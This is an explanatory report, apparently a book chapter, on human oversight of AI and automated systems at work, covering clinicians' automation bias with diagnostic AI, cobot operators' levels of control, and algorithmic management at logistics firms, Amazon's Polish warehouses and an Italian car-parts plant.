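Heatmaps helped the Siemens inspectors accept correct outputs and overrule wrong ones, but they helped the radiologists only to accept correct ones. The radiologists overruled 50.8% of the AI's errors with heatmaps and 57.7% without them. The AI was wrong on only five images, so this difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that heatmaps help doctors notice errors. The two groups may have differed because a missing component is obvious once a heatmap draws attention to the gap, whereas a faint shadow on a lung stays ambiguous. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

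In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, alone or with one of three kinds of answer from OpenAI's GPT-4. Compared with working alone, accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points with a single diagnosis and by 2.5 with a list of five possible diagnoses, but either gain could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points with step-by-step reasoning, though those answers were about three times as long as the single diagnoses.

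Spitzer and colleagues attribute this gain to radiologists being better able to spot flawed advice, but their figures support that only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 63% to 80% of the time with the list. With a single diagnosis they followed it 25% to 31% of the time, about as often as with the reasoning. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. Radiologists shown the reasoning still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this. But the reasoning had no significant advantage on cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists.

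Citations may make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. This does not prove that the citations changed their minds, because the physicians rated the sources themselves, and those already inclined to switch may have rated them more favorably.

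*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, the main revision to the 2024 meta-analysis, reanalysed the same studies and found that most of them overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions had been right. When participants received both explanations and this feedback, person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse. The pattern is only suggestive because the studies differ in many other ways, but it fits the idea that explanations help only people who have learned when to believe them.

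### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who records her own verdict first can compare it with the machine's output, but she has to do the whole task herself, so the machine no longer saves her time. In a study by Kim and colleagues, radiologists looked at the AI's marks first and needed 136 seconds per scan instead of 179, a saving of about a quarter that they would lose by judging first.

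People sometimes abandon a correct answer when a machine gives a wrong one, even after committing to their own. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians made a diagnosis, reviewed the AI's output and then decided again. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 38.6% to 29.9%. Their lower initial accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong suggests that those cases were harder for people too. Overall, clinicians' accuracy rose from about 50% to 57%, which was still below the AI's 67% on the same assessments.

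The balance between helpful and harmful changes varies widely. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians corrected 110 errors after seeing the AI's answer and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches were harmful. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

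Clinicians can also hold on to their first answer too firmly. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their initial diagnosis, and only 33 of those 104 final diagnoses were right. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Making a judgment before seeing advice may therefore protect people from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to advice in general.

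Experiments in which every participant judges before seeing the AI's answer cannot show whether the order matters. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. In both orders, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a face-matching study, says the evidence that judging first reduces over-reliance is preliminary.

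### Planted errors and other safeguards

These experiments use planted errors to measure automation bias, and Kasneci and Kasneci propose inserting known errors into ordinary work for the same purpose. Neither the trial in Pakistan nor the one with radiology residents tested whether knowing that some errors are planted also keeps reviewers alert. The result from Dratsch and colleagues makes this plausible, since their readers followed many wrong suggestions after an unbroken run of correct ones.

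Planting errors would add little time to a quick task. At the Siemens inspectors' pace of five seconds per board, ten planted photographs would add less than a minute to a batch of 200. Measuring one person's performance takes longer because it requires many planted errors. If an inspector catches 24 of 30, her true rate could still be from roughly 60% to 90%. The factory also has to ensure that no planted error affects a real decision, which is easier with photographs of circuit boards than with patients' records.

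Some safeguards direct attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw neither. Three other language models produced the ratings, so machines helped find the errors. The trial does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the accuracy figure.

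An AI can also withhold its answer when it is uncertain. In the treatment experiment in which an inaccurate AI had lowered clinicians' accuracy from 62% to 50%, withholding uncertain answers brought accuracy back up to 55%. But when the AI abstained, clinicians were more likely to fail to treat patients who needed treatment.

Requiring more effort from reviewers can backfire. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested 2,784 people on an annotation task and found that those who had to correct the errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. The requirement made reporting an error more work than overlooking it. Changing how reviewers are paid can help. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 participants, a redesigned incentive scheme significantly reduced over-reliance, though according to the paper, a badly designed one can make performance worse.

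### Oversight as a job

Most of these experiments involved a single task or a few short sessions, so they reveal little about boredom and cannot show a loss of skill over months, which the section on colonoscopy covers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and, even in this short session, found it ineffective and frustrating.

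*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors found the workload manageable and had considerable freedom in how to do the work. But they described it as repetitive and "like a chore", and did not know whether their comments had any effect. For the first two months the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them influence the assistant.

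In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them, share them with other tutors, send messages to students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it kept explanations short and gave away less in its hints.

The filter helped most with the monotony, because tutors could choose conversations that interested them, though they still called the work repetitive. Sharing gave them a sense of community, and one tutor saved conversations to discuss with colleagues. Seven of the eight said in the questionnaires that they felt more competent than before. But the tutors remained unsure whether their comments mattered, since the assistant had changed only once and they could not trace later answers to anything they had written. Messages to students did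 little to create a connection, because the students were anonymous and could not reply.

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that they had judged the same behaviour to be a problem in one conversation and a good thing in another. Somebody responsible for the course had to decide what counted as a good answer, which no filter or inbox could do. The inspectors in Zug did have a standard, which was whether the circuit board worked.

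Because the study covered eight tutors and only about three weeks of the new interface, it can identify problems better than it can measure improvements. It also did not count how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it does not show whether the changes that made the work more pleasant also made the oversight more effective.

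## Cobots: what operators may decide about the robot

Most participants in these experiments could accept or correct a machine's output but could not change how the machine worked. Depending on the workplace, a person who works with a cobot may be able to do so by pausing the arm, setting its speed, taking a task back from it or rewriting its program. EU-OSHA's OSHwiki cites a 2024 European survey in which 10% of respondents in industry reported using cobots at their workplace.

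### Beside the robot, in sequence or jointly

The OSHwiki distinguishes three forms of work with robots. In coexistence, the person and the robot share a space but not a task, for example when a fitter builds a pump while a robot arm at the next bench tightens screws on something else. In cooperation, they share a goal but do separate tasks, often one after the other. In collaboration, they divide up a single job, such as lifting and positioning a heavy object. Most cobots work side by side with people or in sequence, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body.

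A fitter who only works beside a robot arm makes all the decisions about his own product and none about the robot's, though he can stop the robot. When the person and the robot work in sequence, the person's decisions depend on which steps the robot has taken over. EU-OSHA describes a Slovenian car-parts supplier where a cobot lifts parts of about three kilograms between workstations 600 to 700 times a day, and a worker inspects the finished parts. The company expanded her quality checks once she no longer had to lift. But if all those lifts fall within one eight-hour shift, a new part arrives about every 45 seconds, so whoever sets the arm's speed also limits her time to judge each part. At a Portuguese factory, a cobot sews bags that a worker loads, secures and unloads. He takes no part in the stitching, but he uses the pieces in final assembly, so he is well placed to notice a bad seam.

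Working jointly with a cobot can leave more decisions to the operator. In the German factory where AI chooses which parts an inspector checks, cobots also hold workpieces while workers assemble them, which presumably lets the workers set the pace. The OSHwiki describes hand guiding, in which the operator controls when the arm starts and stops and what path it takes. The arm moves only while she steers it with a control device.

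None of these forms includes a right to reprogram the robot. Employers grant or withhold that right separately, and the OSHwiki advises them to agree in advance on who may program, operate and maintain a cobot.

### What an emergency stop can do

Every collaborative workplace must have an emergency stop, and the operator must be able to halt the robot with a single action. The workplace must also have a protective stop, which sensors can trigger when someone comes too close or touches the arm. If a safety function fails, the robot stops and may resume only after the operator deliberately restarts it from outside the shared space.

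A stop button lets the operator halt the robot, which matters a great deal when someone's hand is in the way. But it cannot make the arm slower, change the order of its tasks or remove a faulty step from its program. After a restart the arm runs the same program, so if it picks up the wrong component every time, the operator can only stop it every time. Stopping also reduces output, which gives an operator with a production target a reason to save the button for emergencies. She is on the loop, with authority to prevent a movement but not to decide how the work is done.

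### An experiment with three levels of control

Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen (2025), in *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, tested what people do when they can do more than pause the robot. They call a worker's discretion over how to meet the demands of the job "job decision latitude", and distinguish four kinds for work with a cobot: pausing and resuming it, changing its speed, moving tasks between person and robot, and changing its program. In almost all the earlier studies they found, engineers had fixed the arrangement in advance.

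Forty Dutch students, most of them on technical degree courses and none with much recent cobot experience, assembled customised keyboards in a laboratory. Each student built five keyboards by hand and then the same five with a cobot. Each keyboard needed 40 keys in prescribed positions, and students had to finish it within seven and a half minutes, with no errors at first submission. The cobot could fetch the empty keyboard, scan its barcode, collect the keys in order and check the finished product.

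The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first could only pause the cobot, which did all four tasks at a fixed, moderate speed. The second could also change its speed and take tasks back, and the third could change its program as well. To test alertness, the researchers asked questions about the state of the work and programmed the cobot to collect three wrong keys.

| Result | Pause only (15 people) | Also speed and tasks (13 people) | Also the program (12 people) |
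|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboards correct and on time, by hand | 46 | 46 | 43 |
| Keyboards correct and on time, with cobot | 49 | 46 | 39 |
| Keyboards finished faster than by hand | 16 of 75 (21%) | 28 of 64 (44%) | 21 of 59 (36%) |
| People who passed all levels of the awareness test | 9 of 15 | 5 of 13 | 8 of 12 |
| People who handled most wrong-key tests correctly | 6 of 15 | 4 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
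| Requests for help | 12 | 8 | 22 |

Only three of the 15 students in the first group paused the cobot, once or twice each. Ten said having only this option was very limiting, and wanted to change the speed and the division of tasks. In the second group, 12 of 13 students made the arm faster and ten took over at least one of its tasks, usually a quick one such as scanning the barcode. They let the cobot search for keys and inspect the result.

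More control went with faster work, but in every group the cobot failed to speed up more than half of the keyboards. It mainly helped people who had been slow by hand. The number of keyboards built correctly and on time hardly changed in the first two groups and fell slightly in the third. When a keyboard had met the standard by hand but missed it with the cobot, it was always because it was finished late. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that students with more control built worse keyboards, only that using the control took time.

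Half of the third group changed a program. Some shortened the pauses between steps, and some removed the command that made the cobot collect wrong keys. Removing that command partly explains the group's good result on the wrong-key tests, because those students no longer had to notice the fault. Wolffgramm and colleagues also think that studying the program kept people attentive. Students in this group could stop a mistake from recurring, which the pump inspector cannot do.

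The other six said they left the programs alone because of the deadline. They had formal authority to reprogram the cobot, and they had an assistant to help them, but with only seven and a half minutes they had no effective authority. Two students who changed programs without help failed, and their cobots left out keys or halted in unexpected places.

Only four of the 28 students with usable questionnaires improved both their performance and their experience of the work by the researchers' criteria. The groups are too small to rule out chance as the cause of the differences between them. Everyone worked by hand first, so practice may have made the results with the cobot look better. The participants were also students in a single session who knew they would not have to do the job again the next day.

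### Cobots in 15 Dutch firms

In *Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces*, Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 operators and 16 managers at 15 small and medium-sized manufacturers that had used a cobot for between six months and six years. They asked whether cobots had made production more resilient, meaning that a unit meets more varied demands and performs better than before, while the work remains acceptable to the operator. This definition concerns coping with changing orders more than recovering from a breakdown.

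Of the 20 operators, 15 said that they programmed the cobot. Even so, the firms rarely used it flexibly. Only two firms made a wider range of products with it than before, and batch sizes showed no sign of having changed at any firm. Reprogramming took a long time, and a new product could require new fixtures, so managers reserved the cobot for large or repeated orders. On whether such a change was worth the investment, the manager of one welding cobot said, "Often, the answer is no". At three firms the cobot regularly stood idle because nobody had ordered the few products it could handle. Operators processed the small batches that the cobot could not, so much of the flexibility still came from people.

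The cobots ran unattended for five minutes to ten hours, including evenings and nights. Managers at nine firms said that this or the changed jobs helped them cope with a shortage of workers. Productivity rose at five firms and fell at five others, where the cobot was slower than a person but made up for it by working longer hours.

Faults were harder to notice when the cobot ran unattended. Operators typically watched the first few products and then left to do something else. At nine firms they checked the cobot or its output less as time went on. One operator at a pipe manufacturer measured one part at 11:00, one at 15:00 and one at 16:30. Seven firms inspected fewer products than before the cobot arrived, and at five the cobot regularly stood idle because the operator noticed too late that it had stopped.

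Operators at the other six firms kept up their checks. Some had to finish every product by hand anyway or follow a company rule on inspection. Others could see or hear the cobot from where they worked, or made a habit of walking past. None of these reasons involves being allowed to program the cobot. A firm that wants its operators to notice faults may achieve more by placing their other work near the cobot than by letting them change its software.

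Of the 17 operators who described the cobot's effect on their work, 13 reported only improvements or no change, often because programming and solving faults required new skills, and none reported less autonomy. Many of the students felt that they had less freedom over how and when to work, probably because they had to wait for a slow cobot, while a factory operator can leave it and do something else. The OSHwiki also cites European survey data that associate cobots with less autonomy and more intense work. The Dutch firms may therefore be unrepresentative, either because they are unusually good employers or because they were more willing than most to be interviewed. The findings rely on people's memories of work before the cobot, and the researchers did not count defects themselves.

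### A test station for cash machines

One of the 15 firms, a cable manufacturer, uses its cobot for inspection. The arm places each item in a tester and then drops it into a bin according to the result. A station developed in Paderborn, Germany, goes further by using AI to make the judgment. The research institute Fraunhofer IEM built it with Diebold Nixdorf, which makes cash machines, and the software company verlinked. Fraunhofer's *total versatility flexible test station with cobot* describes how the station checks the cash machines' control panels.

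A central data platform assigns the test. The robot arm moves a camera over the panel to photograph it from several angles, and image-analysis software determines whether the panel is sound. If the software finds a defect, such as a protruding screw or a loose plug, the system notifies the employee responsible, who locates the problem and corrects it. Meanwhile, the robot moves the camera to the next product.

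The employee can presumably see for herself whether the screw protrudes, which gives her some protection against false alarms but none against missed defects, because this is a filtered review like the one in the X-ray case. The test as described also doesn't use touch, whereas a person can tug at a plug that looks firmly seated in a photograph. Fraunhofer calls the checks error-free but publishes no figures on missed defects.

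Fraunhofer IEM's *Flexible use of cobots* describes a second application, a cobot that is to take over tests with real banknotes that employees now do by hand. Employees would monitor the tests and could step in to correct errors. The institute chose partial automation so that companies could adapt the stations to new products and small batches. The project ran from March 2021 to February 2024 with about €1.6 million in funding. It ended with a demonstration of the control-panel station at a trade-fair preview, so there is no record yet of how employees fare with it in daily use.

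According to Fraunhofer, a new version of a product requires only minor changes to the test. *Cobot-supported test stations for intelligent technical systems (CogeP)*, a project summary from it's OWL, the technology network behind the work, likewise describes cobots as simple to teach and program. The Dutch managers' experience gives reason to doubt this. Neither organisation specifies who would make the changes, which matters more to the employee. Assembly staff who make the changes themselves can influence what counts as a defect, but if an engineer makes them, the staff only repair what the software finds.

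### How typical the station is

The division of work in Paderborn is common. Puttero, Verna and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative robots for quality control*, reviewed 26 academic papers and 22 company cases and found that 71% of the applications were visual inspections. In the company cases, people mainly supervised or assisted the robot, supplied it with parts and dealt with malfunctions. The reviewers found no real sharing of tasks.

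The companies differ, however, in whether a person judges the product. At Thales Alenia Space in Italy, a cobot moves a microscope camera over circuit boards for satellites, and software lays the design drawing over the image. An inspector then judges whether the two match. At Koyo Electronics in Japan, a cobot touches a screen with a stylus, and a display shows whether the product has passed. Both cobots relieve inspectors of awkward handling, but Koyo's inspectors no longer have to make the judgment either.

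A cobot can also check parts that nobody checked before. Workers at a Thyssenkrupp car-parts plant in the United States used to inspect two parts every two hours, and a cobot now inspects every part. Even if a person reviewed only the cobot's alarms, the inspection would be more thorough than the old one, provided the camera was reasonably accurate.

Puttero and colleagues took the company cases from the websites of cobot suppliers, which have little reason to publish failures. About half of the academic studies included no industrial test, and many gave little attention to safety.

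### Who should program the cobot

An operator is often the first to see a recurring fault and may know its cause, for example that one supplier's castings sit slightly high in the fixture. If she can adjust the program, the firm can use that knowledge without waiting for an engineer. The students who deleted the faulty command show that even beginners can do this. But neither study by Wolffgramm and colleagues compared how quickly operators and engineers fix faults, so the gain in speed is plausible but unmeasured.

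Safety is the main reason for restricting access. The OSHwiki lists programming changes among the causes of collisions with workers. A risk assessment sets the robot's maximum speed, and the limits on force and pressure apply to a specific workplace. The assessment may therefore not cover a new path or a sharper tool, even if the arm itself is certified. Quality can also suffer, as it did when the two students reprogrammed the cobot without help. Products could start to vary if each shift kept its own version of a program. People may also miss faults in their own programs. An operator of an assembly cobot told Wolffgramm and colleagues that if he had configured it right, "nothing can go wrong".

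The evidence favours giving operators partial access over full access or none. Engineers can set the safety limits and build tested modules, such as "scan" or "collect", for operators to choose from. Wolffgramm and colleagues recommend starting this way and giving operators access to the programs themselves only later. The experiment also suggests that operators who are allowed to edit programs need an expert to call on and time that does not count against their output.

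Control over speed needs some care even within the safety limits. The students who could change the speed and the tasks but not the program had the largest share of faster keyboards and the lowest scores on both tests of alertness. They had mostly set the arm to a pace they struggled to keep up with, and many failed to notice when it brought the wrong keys.

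## Algorithmic management: what supervisors and workers can still decide

In algorithmic management, software measures or directs workers, and the human in the loop is usually a manager. A cobot operator can sometimes slow down an arm they find too fast, but workers managed by software depend on what their manager can change and on any limits they have negotiated on the software's use. At one German logistics company, the workers' representatives won strict limits on surveillance, but the workers still had almost no say in what the company did with the results.

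### Measuring movements at a logistics company

Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024), in *Between control and participation*, studied a company they call LogisticsCorp, which is headquartered in Germany and has more than 10,000 employees across Europe. LogisticsCorp introduced motion-tracking software from AnalyticsTech, their name for a supplier with about 50 employees. Selected workers wear sensors for two weeks, while other sensors are fixed in the building. Each sensor produces 3,000 to 4,000 data points per second. An AI algorithm identifies movements such as walking, bending and lifting. The software then uses a digital map of the shop floor to calculate walking distances, waiting times and the share of movements that strain the body.

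LogisticsCorp's engineers previously estimated how long a task should take by adding up standard times for basic movements such as grasping and releasing. They also had totals for each site, such as the number of deliveries, but could not tell from these why some processes ran slowly.

The software produces charts and indicators, not recommendations, so nothing on the shop floor changes until somebody interprets them and proposes a change. Krzywdzinski and colleagues divide the project into three phases, and different people had something to contribute in each.

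| Phase | Who took part | What they knew | What workers could influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Central production managers, local managers, AnalyticsTech, works council | What the technology could do, how the sites worked, what the law allowed | The terms of use, through the works council |
| Producing data | Process engineers, data scientists, local managers, workers | How people do the tasks in practice and where problems arise | Whether the measurement succeeded |
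| Analysing data | Process engineers, data scientists, local managers | How to read the data and turn them into changes | Nothing |

The central production managers wanted better data because, as their head put it, a lot had come "from gut feeling". They had no savings target at the start. They depended on AnalyticsTech for the technology and on local managers to judge whether the results were plausible and useful. They also needed approval from the works council, which employees elect to represent them, because German law requires it for any technical system that can monitor performance.

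The Central Works Council, which consists of representatives from all the sites, had its IT committee check the software against data protection law. The company then tried the software at four sites, each with the consent of the local works council, before the company and the Central Works Council signed an agreement. Employees may refuse to take part. The company may use the data only in anonymous form and only to improve processes, and may not take measurements during breaks. The software can monitor individuals in real time, so only the agreement prevents the company from using it that way.

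Krzywdzinski and colleagues call the resulting strategy process-oriented because it is meant to find bottlenecks and poor layouts. A workforce-oriented strategy would be used to find unused minutes in each worker's day. The two are hard to separate, however, because the company intended to use the figures from its best sites to set targets for the others. Anonymity protects a slow worker from a reprimand, but headquarters can still ask a whole site to work faster. The researchers report no such demand, and managers assured workers that there would be no staff cuts.

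Workers had the most power while the company was producing the data. The engineers surveyed them about awkward workstations, machine problems and waiting times, and visited the shop floor before deciding where to put the sensors. Much of what the engineers collected was probably relational tacit knowledge, which people can pass on if someone asks.

Workers could also spoil the measurement. Engineers reported that people who distrusted it had refused to wear the sensors, removed sensors from their places or deliberately worked more slowly. Managers therefore tried hard to win them over, with partial success. The explanations were technical and hard to understand, and workers repeatedly called themselves "lab rats". They accepted the measurement mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders, and few understood why the company needed it.

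After the measurement, the company no longer needed the workers' cooperation. Process engineers from headquarters led the analysis, and one described going through about 500 charts in a project to find anomalies and propose improvements. Data scientists prepared the charts, and local managers helped identify problems. The proposals included layouts that required less walking, packaging machines at bottlenecks, and new racks where people had to bend or reach overhead too often. These changes may well have made the work physically easier, but the workers had no part in choosing them.

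### Why knowledge moved to headquarters

Without detailed data, an engineer has to ask the workers at a packing station why it is slow, or time them with a stopwatch. In lean production, a widespread approach to cutting waste in manufacturing, workers do part of this analysis in improvement workshops. Sensors and experienced engineers can now supply enough detail to make the workshops seem unnecessary. Workers contribute what they know through a survey and the sensors, and headquarters keeps the result.

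The works council's agreement did not prevent this because it restricted what the company could learn about individuals but gave workers no role in interpreting the data. Krzywdzinski and colleagues advise employee representatives to negotiate for such a role as well as for data protection.

Headquarters needed local managers to persuade workers and check the results, but the same results made the managers' sites easier to compare and control from above. LogisticsCorp became less dependent on its supplier, AnalyticsTech. It spent several years training its own engineers, then licensed the software and did the measurements and analysis itself.

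The evidence about workers is the weakest part of the study. The researchers conducted 16 long interviews with managers, engineers and data scientists, but spoke to workers only informally during a two-day visit to one site. They did not measure how much influence workers had before the software arrived. LogisticsCorp had no improvement workshops, and the study does not show that it ever held any. The claim that software displaces such workshops therefore rests on a comparison with lean production elsewhere, and Krzywdzinski and colleagues present it as a hypothesis to test. From interviews with AnalyticsTech's managers, they found no customer that used the technology to give workers more power.

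### Amazon's middle managers in Poland

The engineers at LogisticsCorp decided what the data meant, but managers at Amazon's warehouses in Poland receive forecasts and performance figures from systems they do not control. *The Algorithm's Middlemen* reports interviews with 26 of these managers, from entry-level area managers to operations managers, 14 in 2018–2019 and 12 in 2023–2025. Warehouse software tracks workers' speed, errors and breaks, and helps predict how much work there will be and how many people it will require.

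Almost all the managers privately doubted the forecasts. One said that three or four systems for predicting deliveries and unloading gave conflicting results. The same manager had noticed that weeks of summer rain in Germany, which many Polish warehouses supply, led to a surge in online orders. The managers on site planned overtime and called the temp agencies, while the data team in Seattle seemed to miss the connection. Another manager put the error rate at up to 40 or 50%.

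Some managers kept their own spreadsheets. When they disagreed with the official plan, they adjusted staffing through overtime or leave without telling their superiors. If the numbers later didn't match, they could explain the difference with what one manager called "a good, cohesive narrative".

Managers had more open discretion over individual workers. One manager said they could set aside a poor productivity report if, for example, the worker's computer had broken. Another team considered people's abilities when assigning positions, and might give an older worker a job that did not require reading small type on a scanner. In appraisals, managers defended workers or argued for their promotion by citing Amazon's "Leadership Principles". One manager tried to start conversations about low productivity by asking whether something had gone wrong.

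The pump inspector might have an override button but lack the time or protection to use it. The Amazon managers, by contrast, could often change the staffing plan in practice, but had no recognised right to reject the forecast behind it. Because they hid their corrections, headquarters could not learn from them, and the same error could return in the next wet summer. Workers could not count on leniency either, because it depended on which manager they had. *The Algorithm's Middlemen* argues that such quiet resistance even stabilises the system, because it keeps the warehouses running and makes the software's control easier to bear.

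Managers who disagreed openly took a greater risk. One often sided with employees against the human resources department and lost its support, so nobody warned this manager that "someone was setting a trap". Another asked two or three questions at the end of a meeting and received a reprimand the next day for making the site look bad. This manager said that French and British colleagues could say on European calls that a demand was impossible, but the Polish managers could not. A third had learned to keep quiet when something seemed wrong. One manager said that even hidden leniency was impossible to keep up for long because of the extra work and explaining it required.

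These managers had knowledge and some practical power, but lacked the protection that Kasneci and Kasneci include among the conditions of real oversight. Their accounts may not be typical. The researchers treat Amazon's Polish warehouses as an extreme case, and they acknowledge that recruiting through informal networks could attract the most frustrated managers. To reduce this bias, they looked for interviews that contradicted the main pattern and compared the managers' accounts with company documents.

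Nobody compared the private spreadsheets with the official forecasts. The managers may have been right about the rain, but people remember their successful predictions more easily than their failed ones. As with the circuit-board inspectors, overriding the software helps only if the corrections do more good than harm, which interviews cannot establish.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, also found that managers play a large part in resolving discrepancies in the system. It contrasts this with some theorists' view that software would leave warehouse managers nothing to decide, and with Craig Gent's earlier research, which found managers absent from the shop floor. The workers still relied on online communities to make sense of the algorithms, which suggests that their managers could not or did not explain everything.

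### Autonomy and accountability in the OECD survey

Managers in the OECD's six-country survey were more positive about their own position. Of those who use algorithmic management tools, 60% think the tools have improved their decisions. The survey links this to more information, faster decisions and more autonomy. Managers also often reported greater job satisfaction, according to *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, the working paper on the survey.

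The two groups of managers may both be right. Software that lists who is free lets a shift manager fill a gap without consulting anyone, whereas an Amazon manager who receives a forecast from headquarters is expected to follow it and explain any deviation. The OECD survey covers both simple scheduling tools and systems that rank or sanction workers, so its average can hide large differences. It also records managers' opinions of their own decisions, which nobody checked against results. In the survey, American managers commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, but managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

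Nearly two-thirds of the managers had at least one concern about the tools. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, and 27% reported inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health. Concerns were most common in the United States, where firms use the most tools. Even a manager who is free to accept or reject a recommendation may not know who will answer for a mistake.

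*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) offers an explanation based on interviews with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. It describes an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which a worker remains accountable for an outcome although some or all of the authority to decide it has shifted to the software. Bank employees in the study had to explain loan refusals that an automated system had issued. In management, the software sometimes directed work outright and in other cases made a recommendation that became the expected course of action.

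Managers may find it hard to reject a recommendation they are expected to follow, even if they have the formal authority to do so. A manager who follows it can point to the software if the decision turns out to be wrong, but one who rejects it has to defend a personal judgment. This incentive could lead managers to follow recommendations they know are poor, even without automation bias. Lee and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, and only five of their interviewees were in the management group, including two who worked as crew members at a chain.

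### A car-parts plant near Naples

Software can direct work in detail and still leave workers some influence over improvements. EU-OSHA's *AI-based worker management in an automotive parts manufacturer in Italy* (2024) describes a plant in the province of Naples with 49 full-time workers. The plant coats synchroniser rings, a car gearbox part, and produced more than 6.8 million in 2023. Operators work mostly alone in closed cells and can carry out the whole process at their workstation.

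When an operator logs in with a personal badge, a screen shows the assigned workstation, the shift and the required protective equipment. The operator must complete checklists on quality, safety and production before starting, and the system prompts for product statistics about every two hours. At the end of each shift, the production manager automatically receives a report on each workstation's output and problems.

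People still make several of the decisions behind these instructions. The production manager decides the assignments and launches new orders. The software uses past breakdowns to suggest how often to service the machines, but the maintenance manager can change the interval directly. The worker who delivers materials can rearrange the delivery schedule as priorities change.

The operators' authority is more limited. They told the researcher that they felt more autonomous because they could look up their assignments without asking a supervisor, although they knew that the production manager had chosen those assignments. They also felt authorized to report a bottleneck directly, and felt that the record would support them. Some of the relief came from having less to remember, because the system reminds them of each step and confirms that they have completed it.

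Workers influence the process mainly through a scheme for suggesting improvements. The company pays workers for the proposals it adopts, and pays double if a proposal improves health or safety. Workers' ideas have led to benches that adjust their height automatically and to a machine that positions the rings itself, which reduces the risk of burns. One proposal separated general requests for help from maintenance requests in the digital system. The company also collected workers' suggestions when it introduced its planning software, and tested later tools with operators on the line.

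The plant has this kind of involvement, which LogisticsCorp lacked, without a works council or a formal union body. A national industry agreement covers the workers, and they have elected two colleagues to represent them on matters such as bonus criteria. But the company decides which proposals to adopt and could end the scheme. LogisticsCorp's employees, by contrast, have an enforceable agreement on anonymity but no part in the analysis. In Naples, the badge and workstation records could presumably show how an individual performed, but workers said that they regarded the data as a means of support and communication, not of control.

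The favourable account should be read with some caution. EU-OSHA drew on company documents, observation at the plant, and interviews with operators, managers and outside safety experts. In a workforce of 49, an operator who criticises the system may be easy to identify. Everyone interviewed confirmed that the work had become faster, which the report calls work intensification, and the company later added a daily break as productivity rose. Workers had been there for 15 years on average and had taken part in the plant's earlier reorganisation. Their trust may owe more to that history than to the software, so workers at a company without it might respond differently to the same screens.

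### Works councils and the spread of monitoring

Gabriel Burdin of Leeds University Business School and co-authors found that employee representation increased the use of digital monitoring in European establishments, although an employer might expect representatives to delay or block it. Part of their evidence comes from rules that make representation depend on an establishment's size. Comparing establishments near the size threshold helps separate the effect of representation from other differences between large and small employers.

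Workers at LogisticsCorp were willing to wear the sensors largely because they trusted the works council, and without its agreement the company might have had unusable data or no project at all. This suggests that representation can make monitoring more workable for the employer while restricting what the employer does with it. In an exploratory analysis, Burdin and co-authors also found that monitoring was associated with more innovation in work processes, particularly where employees had representation and many had to solve unfamiliar problems. This association does not show that monitoring caused the innovation or that workers benefited from it.

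Almost two-thirds of the firms in the OECD survey consult workers or their representatives about algorithmic management, but consultation can mean anything from an information meeting to a veto. LogisticsCorp held information meetings at which the head of central production explained the project's goal to workers, and it also negotiated binding limits with the works council on what the software could do. The meetings helped to secure participation, but Krzywdzinski and colleagues do not report that they led to any change in the design.

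### An experiment on human oversight of an algorithmic manager

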